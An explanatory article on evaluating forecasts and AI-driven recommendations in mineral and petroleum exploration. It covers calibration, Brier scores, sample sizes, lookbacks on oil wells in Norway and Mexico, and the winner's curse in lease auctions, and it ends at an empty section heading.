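# Evaluating AI recommendations when the outcome is known only years later and at great cost

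## Why late, rare and costly outcomes make advice hard to judge

Some AI systems recommend expensive, irreversible actions that take years to prove right or wrong. In mineral exploration, for example, companies feed maps, rock-sample data and geophysical measurements into machine-learning models that score places by how likely they are to hold a deposit. Suppose a model ranks a thousand drilling targets, and the company, which can afford to drill ten, drills the top ten and finds copper in one. The company may wait a decade or more to learn whether that copper can support a mine, but it has to decide long before then whether to use the model to choose the next ten holes.

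A drug company faces much the same problem when software proposes a molecule for clinical trials. In both fields, the ground truth (the outcome that shows whether a prediction was right) becomes known only after people have made the decisions it would have informed. Explorers had this problem long before they had AI, and they developed their working methods around it.

### From survey to mine

*The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (Caers, 2025) describes exploration as a search that can begin at the scale of a continent and narrow to a single drill hole as each round of data rules out ground.

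| Stage | What explorers do | What they can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Map the geology; measure gravity and magnetism from aircraft | Which regions have the right rocks and structures |
| Target | Survey on the ground; test soils for traces of metal | Where a buried deposit would explain the readings |
| Drill hole | Bring up rock from depth and assay it | Whether there is metal along one narrow line |
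| Resource estimate | Drill many more holes on a grid | How much metal there is, at what grade, and how continuous it is |
| Mine | Study feasibility, get permits, raise money, build | Whether the ore repays the cost of digging it up |

Exploration drills cut holes roughly 1.5 to 4 inches across, according to Penn State's *Lesson 3.1*. A hole that finds nothing therefore rules out metal only in a thin column of rock, not in the rock beside it. A hole that does find metal doesn't show how far the metal extends.

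Kreuzer, Etheridge and colleagues (2008), in *Linking Mineral Systems Models to Quantitative Risk Analysis and Decision-Making in Exploration*, estimated the probabilities and costs of these steps for one copper-gold prospect. They listed seven things that must all have happened for ore to form there, such as molten rock rising to the right depth and fractures opening around it, and multiplied their probabilities to get 6.45%. Drilling four holes to 300 meters to test for ore would cost about $0.3 million. If the drill hit ore-grade rock, there was a 30% chance that grid drilling, at $4 million, would outline a big enough deposit, and then an 85% chance that a $10 million feasibility study would be favorable. Together, these probabilities gave the prospect a 1.6% chance of reaching a favorable feasibility study. This was a good prospect. Kreuzer and colleagues give the usual rate of finding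 a future mine as 0.03% to 0.5% in greenfield exploration (new ground) and 1% to 5% in brownfield exploration (near known deposits).

### Four obstacles

Exploration rarely leads to a mine. Resources Victoria's *What Does Minerals Exploration Involve* (2020) shows 500 to 1,000 early-stage explorations for every producing mine, which fits the greenfield range above. Schodde (2023), in *Exploration*, places 19 of the 737 deposits found worldwide since 2012 in the top tier, which consists of large, long-lived, low-cost mines that can make a company successful. On Schodde's rough valuations, those 19 hold close to half of the value discovered. An explorer's hit rate can therefore be respectable even if it misses the most valuable deposits, or poor even if it finds them.

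The outcomes also come late. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, finds that 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. In an earlier S&P Global study of 127 mines, the range was six to 32 years. A mine that opens in 2026 after an average wait comes from a discovery made around 2012, so it provides little evidence about the models explorers use now.

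A long delay also lets other causes affect the outcome. Ecuador revoked the environmental license of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after granting it, and Manalo sees no current path to a mine there. The revocation has no bearing on whether the geologists were right about the gold. Such setbacks are common. MinEx Consulting's *Brownfield exploration gives copper supply breathing time* (2026) reports that half of all copper projects at the feasibility or pre-feasibility stage are stalled because of poor economics or social and environmental problems. A recommendation based on correct geology will therefore often fail if it is judged by whether the site became a mine.

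Exploration is also expensive. Schodde puts the average cost of a discovery at $218 million for 2011 to 2020, up from $65 million for 1975 to 2005, in constant dollars. Small exploration companies, known as juniors, spent an average of $400,000 each on early-stage work in 2025, according to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026). That is roughly the price Kreuzer and colleagues gave in 2008 for a first round of drilling, so a company of this size may get only one test by which to judge its advisers.

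Finally, explorers learn the outcome only at the targets they drill. The budget leaves out 990 targets, so any ore under them goes uncounted. Statisticians call this kind of data selective labels.

Advice is even harder to judge when the decision can't be reversed. Caers defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and a drill hole fits because the money is gone whatever the core shows. A company that drills the model's top ten targets doesn't learn what its own geologists' top ten would have yielded, so it can't tell how much of any success to credit to the model. Explorers limit their losses by committing money in steps, with the option to stop or sell after each, as in Kreuzer and colleagues' decision tree. But stepwise spending also reduces the evidence, since only targets that looked good at one stage produce an outcome at the next.

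Even when an outcome is known, people may not learn from it. In Caers's experience with companies, drilling often finds nothing of interest, and the explorers move on to the next anomaly without working out why.

### What a good forecast would look like

The simplest measure of advice is the hit rate, the share of tested recommendations that succeeded. It is informative only when compared with the base rate, the share of all comparable cases that succeed before anyone makes a prediction, and only if both use the same definition of success. Rates vary widely with that definition. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) counts the share of copper drill holes with "significant results" since 2021 and gets 20% in Australia and 33% in Argentina. The rate is higher when counted by project, since 139 of the 226 copper projects that reported drilling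 in 2025, or 62%, had significant results. If success means a mine, the rate is a few percent at best.

Many systems give probabilities, which allow finer tests. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, however high or low the probabilities are overall. A forecaster can easily be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

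Suppose three of ten drilling targets hold ore. Forecaster A gives every target a 30% chance. A is perfectly calibrated, because three in ten succeed, but these forecasts don't help anyone choose where to drill. Forecaster B gives five targets 60% and the other five 0%. All three targets with ore are among the first five, so B is also calibrated and has halved the number of targets to search. Forecaster C gives 90% to the three targets with ore and 70% to the other seven. C's probabilities are far too high, but drilling the three targets C ranks highest would find all the ore.

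The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. For A, three successes each contribute (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and seven failures each contribute (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.21. B scores 0.12. C scores 0.346, the worst of the three, even though it ranks the targets perfectly. C deserves its poor score because its probabilities would mislead anyone who used them to work out what a target is worth. But C is the best choice for a company that only wants to know which three holes to drill.

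Rare outcomes make Brier scores hard to interpret. Suppose ten of the thousand targets in the opening example would become mines. A forecaster who gives every target a 1% chance scores 0.0099. A much better model that gives 50% to twenty targets, including all ten future mines, and 0% to the rest scores 0.005. The scores differ by only 0.0049, even though the second forecast could be worth billions of dollars.

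Explorers need both discrimination and calibration, but for different decisions. Discrimination matters when a company decides how far down its ranked list of targets to drill. *Budget Allocation and the Stopping Problem in Mineral Exploration* (Green, 2018) models how many targets to test before leaving an area, given how the ranking variable is distributed among real deposits and among barren ground. If the ranking has no discrimination, the tenth hole is as likely to hit a deposit as the first. The company also needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to drill there at all, because the expected value of a hole is the probability of success multiplied by the payoff.

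Forecasters can also easily lose calibration without noticing. Kreuzer and colleagues consider someone who knows nothing about a random spot on Earth and modestly gives each of their seven conditions a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 0.8%, which is well above the chance of a first ore-grade hit at most early-stage projects that skilled teams propose, according to a BHP geologist they consulted.

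### How many holes it takes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model really beats its geologists. It drills one group of targets that the model chose and another that the geologists chose, then compares hit rates. The number of targets it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true hit rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the groups don't differ, the test will report a difference only 5% of the time, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it four times in five.

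For hit rates of 1% and 2%, the bracket is 0.0295 and the squared gap is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300. For 35% and 50%, the bracket is about 16 times as large, at 0.4775, but the squared gap is 225 times as large, at 0.0225, so n drops to about 170. Doubling a 1% hit rate would transform an exploration company, but detecting the improvement takes a large sample because the rate rises by only one percentage point.

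Two groups of 2,300 make 4,600 targets, while S&P Global counted 1,244 projects worldwide that reported any drilling in 2025. Comparing the model with a known base rate of 1% instead of a second group would cut the requirement to a little under 1,000 targets, but the base rate isn't known precisely enough to do this. The greenfield range that Kreuzer and colleagues quote runs from 0.03% to 0.5%, a factor of about 17, so a doubling of the success rate would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the base rate.

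Ten holes can barely distinguish a method with a true hit rate of 1% from one with a rate of 2%, since all ten miss 90% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher. Even a very good method can produce a run of failures, so such a run is weak evidence against it. Chapman (1970) asked how many straight failures should persuade an explorer to give up, treating each well as a random draw. On that assumption, ten straight failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any hit rate up to 26%. Ten-hole results are also unreliable at higher hit rates. A method that succeeds 35% of the time will score five or more hits in about a quarter of ten-hole programs, and a method that succeeds half the time will score four or fewer in more than a third.

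Ten drill holes can reliably reveal only a very large improvement in the hit rate. If the base rate is 1%, two or more hits in ten would happen by luck only 0.4% of the time, so a company that got them would have good reason to think its model had helped. But the model would need a true hit rate of about 27% to have an 80% chance of producing two or more hits. Even with a fifteenfold gain, to a hit rate of 15%, the company would get fewer than two hits slightly more often than not. Mern (2026), who works for Terra AI, a company that builds such systems, acknowledges in *AI-Enabled Mineral Exploration* that AI for finding new deposits faces long validation times because even a substantial improvement in targeting can leave the discovery rate low.

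Singer and Kouda (1999), in *Examining risk in mineral exploration*, warn of gambler's ruin, where an explorer runs out of money before making a discovery, and suggest joint ventures as a way to examine more prospects. At a 1% hit rate, it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A company that can afford only ten may go bankrupt while following excellent advice, and an observer could learn almost nothing about the advice from that failure.

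The usual solution is to count a result that comes sooner and more often than a new mine. *Identification of Targets in a Silver Vein District Using Machine Learning* (Harris, Lugones and colleagues, 2026) did this near an old Mexican silver mine. Explorers had drilled 34 of the model's targets, and 20 of them (59%) returned more than 50 parts per million of silver, the lowest grade worth processing at the plant. With 34 targets, the 95% range for that hit rate is still wide, from about 42% to 74%. Judging the model also requires knowing how often geologists working without it hit the same grade in the same district. This test is much faster than waiting for a mine, but it only measures whether drilling finds silver, in a district where people have mined it since 1757.

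## Oil wells in Norway and Mexico: forecasts compared with drilling results

Oil explorers get their first results sooner than miners do. Soon after a company finishes drilling a wildcat, a well meant to find a new accumulation of oil or gas, it knows whether the well has found petroleum that flows. Oil companies also record a probability of success and an estimated size for each prospect before drilling, because they need both to calculate the well's value. The industry calls a comparison of these forecasts with the results a lookback. Companies and governments have made lookbacks since the 1980s, so oil has an unusually long record of expert forecasts and their outcomes.

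### What a company forecasts

The first forecast is the probability of geological success, or PoS. Explorers calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions needed for petroleum to accumulate, as Kreuzer and colleagues did for ore. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* lists six conditions: a structure that can trap petroleum, a reservoir rock, pores that let fluid flow, a seal that stops the petroleum escaping, a source rock that got hot enough to produce petroleum, and a path from source to trap that was open at the right time. Companies use four to 19 such factors, most commonly five to seven.

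Past wells can supply some of these probabilities. Peel and Brooks, in *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics*, recommend the estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n wells. If a seal held in nine of ten earlier wells, this gives 83% rather than the observed 90%. After a single successful well, it gives 67% rather than 100%. The formula assumes that the earlier wells resemble the new one, which they won't if companies drilled the best prospects first.

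Because the factors are multiplied, slightly cautious estimates of each one can lower the PoS considerably. Six factors at 91% give a PoS of 57%, while six at 84% give 35%, and a reviewer could easily accept either set of estimates.

The second forecast is how much petroleum the well will find if it succeeds. The explorer sets a range for each quantity that determines this volume, such as the reservoir's area, thickness and porosity. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to build a distribution. The P90 is the volume that a discovery has a 90% chance of exceeding, so it is the low estimate. The P50 is the middle estimate and the P10 is the high one. If the ranges are right, 10% of discoveries will be smaller than their P90, 10% will be larger than their P10, and 80% will fall in between.

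A single well can't show that a probability of success (PoS) was wrong. Peel and Brooks, in *What to expect when you are prospecting*, note that a PoS describes what the explorer knows, since the petroleum is either there or it isn't. A lookback therefore has to pool wells, comparing the average PoS with the share of wells that succeeded and counting how many discoveries fell inside their forecast ranges.

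### Norway's reporting rule

In most countries companies can keep these forecasts to themselves. In 1996 Norway's offshore regulator started a project with the industry to compare forecasts with results, and the two later agreed to make the reporting permanent. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Wildcat wells more than 20 years old* sets out the rule, which requires an operator to report both its forecast and its result within six months of drilling a wildcat.

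The regulator thus receives the forecast together with the result, so a company could in principle alter the forecast to make it look more accurate. Such changes would hide errors, so they can't explain the ones the regulator found. Outsiders had to wait much longer than the regulator to check the forecasts. KeyFacts Energy's *NPD releases more prognosis and result data from wildcat wells* (2021) describes a release of data on wells from 1990 to 2000. In 2023 the confidentiality period for interpreted data fell from 20 years to five, and *Prognosis and result*, a table from the Norwegian Offshore Directorate (the regulator's new name), now gives operators' figures for each well.

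The regulator has compared forecast and discovered volumes several times. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* gives these results:

| Forecasts | Average overstatement of volume | Discoveries inside the forecast range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License applications, 8th to 14th rounds | 2.2 times | 20% |
| 195 wildcats, 1990–1997 | 2.5 times | not given |
| Wildcats, 1998–2007 | 2.5 times | not given |
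| Oil discoveries, 2007–2016 | 1.4 times | 58% |
| Gas discoveries, 2007–2016 | 2.1 times | 47% |

The regulator distrusted the first of these studies because companies applying for licenses may have strategic reasons to exaggerate. It then looked at the operators' own estimates from before drilling. These were overstated by even more, so exaggerating to win licenses can't be the main cause. Better data didn't solve the problem either. Most of the prospects in the 1998–2007 study had three-dimensional seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock, and the factor was still 2.5.

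The figure of 1.4 for oil isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the last study compared volumes per drilling target and the earlier studies compared them per well. A well can have several targets. Suppose a company expects ten million barrels in each of three targets, and the well finds eight million in one and nothing in the others. If the company's forecast for the well was the sum of the three, it was nearly four times the volume found. The forecast for the successful target was only 1.25 times the volume found there. The last study also left out surprise discoveries, which had no forecast. Some of the apparent improvement may be real, but these numbers don't show how much.

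In the 2007–2016 study, 36% of the oil discoveries were smaller than the P90 and only 6% were larger than the P10, when each figure should have been 10%. The oil ranges were mainly too high. For gas, 37% of discoveries were smaller than the P90 and 16% were larger than the P10, so the ranges were too narrow as well as too high.

Norwegian explorers aren't unusual in this. *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*, by Bond, Citron and Weaver, compiles fourteen lookbacks from around the world, covering the mid-1980s to 2015. If the forecasts had been unbiased, a fifth of discoveries would have landed in the lowest fifth of their forecast range, but far more did. Westwood's *Prospect risk and benchmarking report* found that 78% of 220 discoveries since 2008 were smaller than the pre-drill P50, the volume that half should fall below. Westwood had to assume that the volumes companies reported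 were P50s. If they were averages, about two thirds of discoveries would fall below them even with perfect forecasts, given a typical range from Westwood's data, because a few very large outcomes pull the average up. Even then, 78% is too many.

The discovered volumes are also estimates, often based on a single well, and later estimates tend to be lower. At 40 Norwegian fields, reserve estimates made when companies planned development were on average almost 20% higher than those made after production started. The forecasts may therefore have overstated volumes by more than the lookbacks suggest.

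One cause is that companies tend to drill the prospects that look biggest. Another is that explorers have to persuade management to drill their prospects. Citron (2020), in *Performance Tracking*, notes that early estimates by the US Geological Survey, whose staff did not have to do this, were relatively accurate.

However, explorers usually underestimate the chance of finding anything. For 300 wells drilled offshore Norway from 1990 to 2002, the average PoS was 29%, but 45% of the wells succeeded. The wells found 55% of the petroleum that the forecasts implied. If companies made about 1.55 times as many discoveries as they expected but found only 55% of the volume, the average discovery was roughly a third of its forecast size, which is fairly close to the regulator's factor of 2.5. The two errors partly cancel when a company multiplies chance by volume, but in Norway the volume error was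 larger.

### Eighty wells in Mexico

Mexico provides a more recent test of PoS. Its regulator, the National Hydrocarbons Commission, discussed companies' prospects in public sessions before drilling, including the PoS and expected volume of each, and posted the recordings on YouTube. It later published the drilling results. Unlike the forecasts on Norway's forms, these were on record before anyone knew the outcome.

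From 2019 to 2021, companies drilled 80 of these prospects and got a clear result. The average PoS was 35%, which implies 28 discoveries. The companies made 46, a success rate of 58%.

The usual calculation of how surprising 46 discoveries are treats the wells as independent, each with a chance of discovery equal to its PoS. The expected number of discoveries is the sum of the 80 probabilities, which is 28. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of PoS × (1 − PoS), which is a little over four. Forty-six is therefore more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the chance of getting that many discoveries or more is about 0.0015%, or one in 67,000.

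This figure is calculated as if the wells were independent, but wells in the same play (a group of prospects with shared geology) tend to succeed or fail together. An article from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) gives an example from the eastern Mediterranean, where Noble Energy gave its Tamar gas prospect a 40% chance and all eight wildcats in the play succeeded. If the eight wells were independent and each had a 40% chance, that would happen less than once in a thousand tries. But if the play worked at all, every well in it had a good chance.

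Suppose the 80 Mexican wells came in ten plays of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same play. The variance would roughly triple, and the chance of 46 or more discoveries would be about 1% instead of 0.0015%. That is still unlikely, but the exact figure is not strong evidence. Better evidence is that forecasts were also too low in other countries. The gap was 16 percentage points in Norway and 11 for 126 wells in the Netherlands from 2005 to 2018, where the average PoS was 53% and the success rate was 64%.

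Grouping the wells by probability of success (PoS) shows where the forecasts were wrong. The groups are small and contain whole numbers of discoveries, so the gaps and the total of 46 are enough to calculate every success rate.

| Stated PoS | Wells | Average PoS | Success rate | Gap (points) | Share of calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20% | 8 | 17% | 50% | 33 | 0.011 |
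| 21–40% | 52 | 30% | 52% | 22 | 0.031 |
| 41–60% | 18 | 53% | 72% | 19 | 0.008 |
| 61–80% | 2 | 71% | 100% | 29 | 0.002 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column of this table on the horizontal axis and the fourth on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, but all four Mexican points lie well above it.

The last column breaks down the calibration part of the Brier score. For each group, square the gap, multiply by the number of wells, and divide by the total:

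Calibration error = (8 × 0.33² + 52 × 0.22² + 18 × 0.19² + 2 × 0.29²) / 80 ≈ 0.053

Zero would be perfect, but groups this small vary by luck, and even a calibrated forecaster would expect to score about 0.01.

The full Brier score starts with the calibration term, 0.053, adds a term for how unpredictable the outcomes were, and subtracts one for discrimination. The unpredictability term is the success rate times the failure rate, 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244. The discrimination term measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the average, and here it is only 0.012. If every well in a group had the group's average PoS, the score would be 0.053 + 0.244 − 0.012 = 0.285.

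A forecaster who gave every well a 50% chance of success would have scored 0.25, which is better than the companies scored on this measure. Choosing 50% would not have required hindsight, because it was close to the world base rate. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* reports that from 2008 to 2017, about half of conventional exploration wells worldwide found petroleum that could flow.

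They would have done worse at choosing wells, though, because the geologists could tell better prospects from worse ones. Of the 34 wells with a PoS above 35%, 74% succeeded, compared with 46% of the other 46 wells. If the PoS had no relation to the outcome, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Still, the geologists' ability to separate good prospects from bad was modest, with an average PoS of 38% for discoveries and 30% for dry holes. In a smaller Norwegian sample of 25 wells that one company took part in from 2011 to 2015, the average PoS was slightly higher for dry holes (27%) than for discoveries (25%).

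Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. If the companies in Mexico had added the 16-point gap from the old Norwegian wells to every forecast probability of success (PoS), their calibration error would have dropped from 0.053 to 0.006. Their Brier score would have been about 0.24, slightly better than forecasting 50% for every prospect. The correction would have required no new geological work and would not have changed the ranking of the prospects.

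### Totals that agree by accident

The Mexican volume forecasts look much more accurate than the Norwegian ones at first. For the 71 wells with published volumes, multiplying each well's probability of success by its expected volume and adding the results gives 3,325 million barrels of oil equivalent. Drilling found 2,966 million, only 11% less.

But the individual forecasts were poor. Of the 37 discoveries with volumes, 21 were more than twice or less than half their forecast size. One company overestimated a prospect by a factor of about 190, and Pemex, the state oil company, underestimated another by a factor of about 12. After the first 53 wells, the companies had found half the volume they expected. Four large Pemex discoveries near the end, all much bigger than forecast, brought the total close to the forecast. Overall, Pemex found 2.4 times the volume it expected, while the international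 companies found a third of what they expected.

So a company that checks only its totals can conclude that its forecasts are good when large errors happen to cancel out. The errors for the next few wells may not cancel out as closely.

### One definition, two errors

Part of the pattern may come from differences in what counts as a discovery. In *A review of exploration activity and results 2015-2017 on the NCS*, Veding notes that operators in Norway don't make clear whether their probability of success (PoS) is the chance of any discovery or of one above some minimum size, and that they don't report the minimum.

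Suppose a company's PoS of 30% is its chance of finding at least five million barrels, and the well finds half a million barrels that flow. A lookback that counts any flowing petroleum as a success will make the PoS look too low. It will also include a discovery far below the P90, which makes the volume forecast look too high. The mismatched definitions then make the forecaster appear to have made both of the industry's usual errors, even if they made neither.

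This probably explains some of the Norwegian record, but it can't easily explain Mexico's, where there were 46 discoveries and only 28 were expected. To account for the whole gap, 18 of the 46 would have to be too small to count, or about 14 of the 37 with published volumes. Only 20 of those 37 held less than forecast, and half held at least 76% of the expected volume. Mexico's regulator doesn't state which definition the companies used, so this could still explain part of the gap.

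### The companies' own verdict

Oil companies that publish comparisons of their own forecasts with drilling results often reach a more favorable conclusion. The largest such study, *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results* (Rudolph and Goulding, 2017), covers 553 prospects from ExxonMobil's conventional wildcat drilling between 1994 and 2015. It concludes that the company's forecasts of both the chance of success and the volume were objective overall. *Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success* gives more detail from the same study, reporting that about 50% of the wells found petroleum and 35% were economic successes, both slightly above forecast. An AAPG overview of the ExxonMobil data puts the economic success rate at about 30% and the median volume error at 40% in either direction.

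Rudolph and Goulding's results are open to doubt because they worked for ExxonMobil, the data are proprietary, and a company with a bad record has less reason to publish it. An average over 20 years can also hide errors that cancel, as the Mexican totals did. Rudolph and Goulding report one such error. Prospects with a direct hydrocarbon indicator, a seismic feature that suggests oil or gas is present, succeeded about twice as often as others and more often than forecast. If the overall forecasts were only slightly low, the remaining prospects probably did about as well as forecast or worse.

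Still, ExxonMobil's average forecast probability of success was probably about right. With 553 wells, a success rate of 35% has a standard error of about two points, so a gap as large as Mexico's 23 points would have been obvious. ExxonMobil also counts a discovery as a success only if it exceeds a set minimum, and its forecasts use the same rule, so forecasts and results define success the same way.

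This is more consistent with the Mexican record than it seems. Most of the gap between forecasts and results there came from Pemex, which had an average PoS of 36% and a success rate of 61% over 46 wells, and from small local companies, with 33% and 67% over 12. The ten international companies, which included Chevron and Shell but not ExxonMobil, had an average PoS of 33% and succeeded in 10 of 22 wells, or 45%. A calibrated forecaster would have at least 10 successes about one time in six. The large international companies may therefore be reasonably calibrated on chance of success while the rest of the industry isn't. However, the international companies were the ones that overestimated volumes in Mexico.

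Results from a small number of wells can be misleading. Forecasts at Anadarko, a US company, matched drilling results well in years when it drilled more than ten exploration wells and poorly in years when it drilled fewer. The company may have forecast more skillfully in busy years, or luck may have averaged out over the larger number of wells. In Mexico, success rates for individual operators ranged from 0 to 100%, and operators with more wells were closer to the average.

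### Review before drilling

Many oil companies have an assurance team, a group outside the project that checks forecasts before management decides whether to drill. In 1997, Chevron published its poor record of forecasting volumes, along with the process it had adopted to improve it. Bond and colleagues, who are consultants to such teams, say that the later improvement came mostly from review, but their source is a personal communication from someone who co-wrote the Chevron study. *Measuring exploration performance and improving exploration predictions* (Johns, Squire and Ryan, 1998) describes how Santos, an Australian company, introduced review and audit in 1993 and tracked its predictions from then on.

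Bond and colleagues' clearest year-by-year record comes from a study of Amoco and BP. In each of the first three years of review, total discoveries fell below the P80 of the company's forecast for all its wells. An unbiased forecaster would have three such years in a row less than 1% of the time. The company then began to reward technical staff when the year's total fell between the P70 and the P30, and the next three years' totals were within the limits management had set. In the seventh year, the wells found far more than expected. The review team traced this to two of the 48 wells, which shared a mistake in converting seismic travel times to depths. The company corrected the method, and the eighth year's total was back within the limits.

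The depth correction shows that a lookback can find a specific, fixable fault. The earlier improvement is harder to credit to review, because the bonus started at about the same time and no comparable company did without them. The bonus criterion was also a doubtful measure of skill. Even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, only 40% of results fall between P70 and P30, and staff can raise that share by widening the range without learning anything more about the rocks.

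Reviewers can make one check before any drilling results arrive. Peel and Brooks show that new data shouldn't raise the average probability of success (PoS) of a set of prospects. For example, if a prospect has a PoS of 35% and a seismic survey will either raise it to 50% or lower it to 10%, the 35% is right only if the survey has a 62.5% chance of raising it, since 0.625 × 50% + 0.375 × 10% = 35%. A company that expects its surveys to raise PoS on average is contradicting its own earlier estimates. If the average PoS of a large portfolio does rise as work proceeds, either the first estimates were too low or the later ones are too high. The check works only if the company keeps the prospects it dropped in the average. Otherwise the average will rise because prospects with lowered estimates have been removed.

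### What dry holes teach

After a dry hole, a company can ask which of the six conditions failed. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* proposes a fixed series of yes-or-no questions for this, starting with the easiest. Rock cuttings and instrument readings from the well show whether there was a reservoir rock. Sideways leakage from the trap is much harder to establish, because wells rarely pass through the rock that should have sealed it. Investigators often blame the side seal only after they have ruled out everything else. Sometimes the prospect does contain petroleum, but the well entered the structure too low to find it.

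Different investigators can therefore reach very different conclusions. For 94 failed targets in the UK North Sea from 2003 to 2013, one analyst blamed a missing trap or seal in 57% of cases and the source rock or migration in 15%. For 2007 to 2016, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate blamed the trap in 28% of cases and the source rock or migration in 46%. Differences in geology may explain some of this, but the evidence also differed. The Norwegian figures rest on what companies reported six months after drilling, and the British ones on that analyst's judgment. A company that gets the cause wrong will adjust the wrong factor when it next estimates a PoS.

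Many companies don't pass on what they learn from drilling. In a 2015 survey that Citron cites, 37 of 48 assurance teams said they regularly reviewed wells after drilling. About half of those 37 shared the compiled results with management every year, and only 40%, or roughly 15 teams, shared them with the exploration staff, who make the forecasts. This may be why PoS estimates haven't clearly become more accurate over the decades. The gap between PoS and success rate was 16 percentage points in Norway in the 1990s, 11 in the Netherlands after 2005, and 23 in Mexico around 2020, though these figures come from different companies in different basins.

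### ExxonMobil changes its method

The best recent evidence that lookbacks can improve forecasts comes from ExxonMobil. *Integrated and improved direct hydrocarbon indicators* (Monigle, Hedayati and Goulding, 2025) describes the company's drilling off Guyana. The company's system for scoring seismic signs of oil and gas gave the prospects there low scores, mostly under 50%, yet they kept succeeding. Liza, the first big discovery, had a seismic score of 40% and a geological chance of success of 22%.

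In 2018 the company checked the system against its past wells. Two of the six features that experts had been scoring were unrelated to success in Guyana or anywhere else. The experts' ratings of their own confidence didn't predict success either. The experts were also too cautious, since prospects they scored above 40% generally succeeded. These results are hard to reconcile with the favorable verdict of 2017, although they concern only the seismic score, not the company's final PoS.

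ExxonMobil redefined the features to suit the shape of each prospect, which cut the Brier score of the seismic forecasts from 0.22 to 0.17. It then replaced the experts' scoring with a machine-learning model trained on 185 past prospects, and the Brier score fell to 0.14. People still rate the features, but the model turns the ratings into a probability. ExxonMobil then combined this probability with the geological one. The combined forecasts gave discoveries an average probability about 30 percentage points higher than dry holes, compared with about 15 points under the separate systems and eight in Mexico.

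These are large gains, but they come mostly from wells whose results ExxonMobil already knew. The company chose the new features because they matched past outcomes, so the method was partly bound to match those outcomes. Monigle and colleagues tried to limit hindsight by using only information from before drilling and by hiding the identity of about 40 test cases. New wells are a stronger test, but the company had drilled only about 20 reservoirs since it adopted the combined method in 2021. With 20 results, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 22 percentage points either way, which is small enough to reveal a very bad forecaster but too large to confirm an improvement of this size.

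Norway may soon provide a larger test. GEO ExPro's *Norway's AlphaGo moment* calls 2025 the country's best exploration year in a decade and reports that Equinor, the largest operator there, credits AI for its recent success. The article offers luck as the alternative explanation. A third possibility is that the prospects were easier, since companies now explore mainly in well-known areas where discoveries are often small, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Resource report 2026*. Norway's success rate was already high, with 229 discoveries from 468 wildcat wells between 2010 and 2024, according to Norskpetroleum's *Exploration activity*.

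Equinor's forecasts for those wells would help to distinguish between these explanations. If AI made the company better at judging prospects, the gap between the PoS of its discoveries and that of its dry holes should have widened. If the prospects were merely easier, PoS should have risen for both. The reporting rule requires companies to give the regulator these forecasts, but most will stay confidential until about 2030.

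## Offshore lease auctions: why the chosen option tends to disappoint

For most of two decades, Norwegian discoveries held only about 40% of the volume that operators had forecast, partly because companies tend to drill the prospects that look biggest. In 1971, three employees of the oil company Atlantic Richfield explained why this kind of choice leads to disappointment. They were studying auctions to find out why the industry had earned so little from the Gulf of Mexico.

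### The winner's curse

The US government sells offshore drilling rights in tracts of about 5,000 acres. Companies submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid, plus a share of any later revenue. In a new area, companies may run seismic surveys before the sale but may not drill, so their estimates of a tract's value can differ widely, even though the oil under it is worth much the same to all of them.

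In *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell argued that the winner of a tract is usually the company that overestimated it most. Suppose a tract is worth $10 million and five companies value it at $4, $7, $10, $13 and $16 million. The estimates are right on average, but if every company bids 80% of its estimate, the winner pays $12.8 million for a $10 million tract. More bidders make this worse, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be further above the true value than the highest of a few. They called this the winner's curse, and thought it could explain why oil companies, leaving aside the cheap leases from before 1950, had earned less in the Gulf than they would have from a credit union.

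Capen told AAPG Explorer, the petroleum geologists' magazine, that the work began in the early 1960s, after Atlantic won nearly everything it bid on at one Gulf sale and then had budget trouble for a couple of years. The researchers simulated auctions on a computer and concluded that a company should bid about 30% of what it thinks a tract is worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Many managers disliked this because low bids win fewer tracts. They also had little to fear from overbidding, since the results took five to ten years to arrive and by then they had changed jobs. Capen recalls that the method saved about $300 million at one sale, but that figure is only the money the company didn't spend, and some of the tracts it lost may have been worth having.

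Bids can be far apart. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The gap shows that the bidders disagreed, but determining whether the winners overpaid requires knowing what the tracts produced.

### What the leases earned

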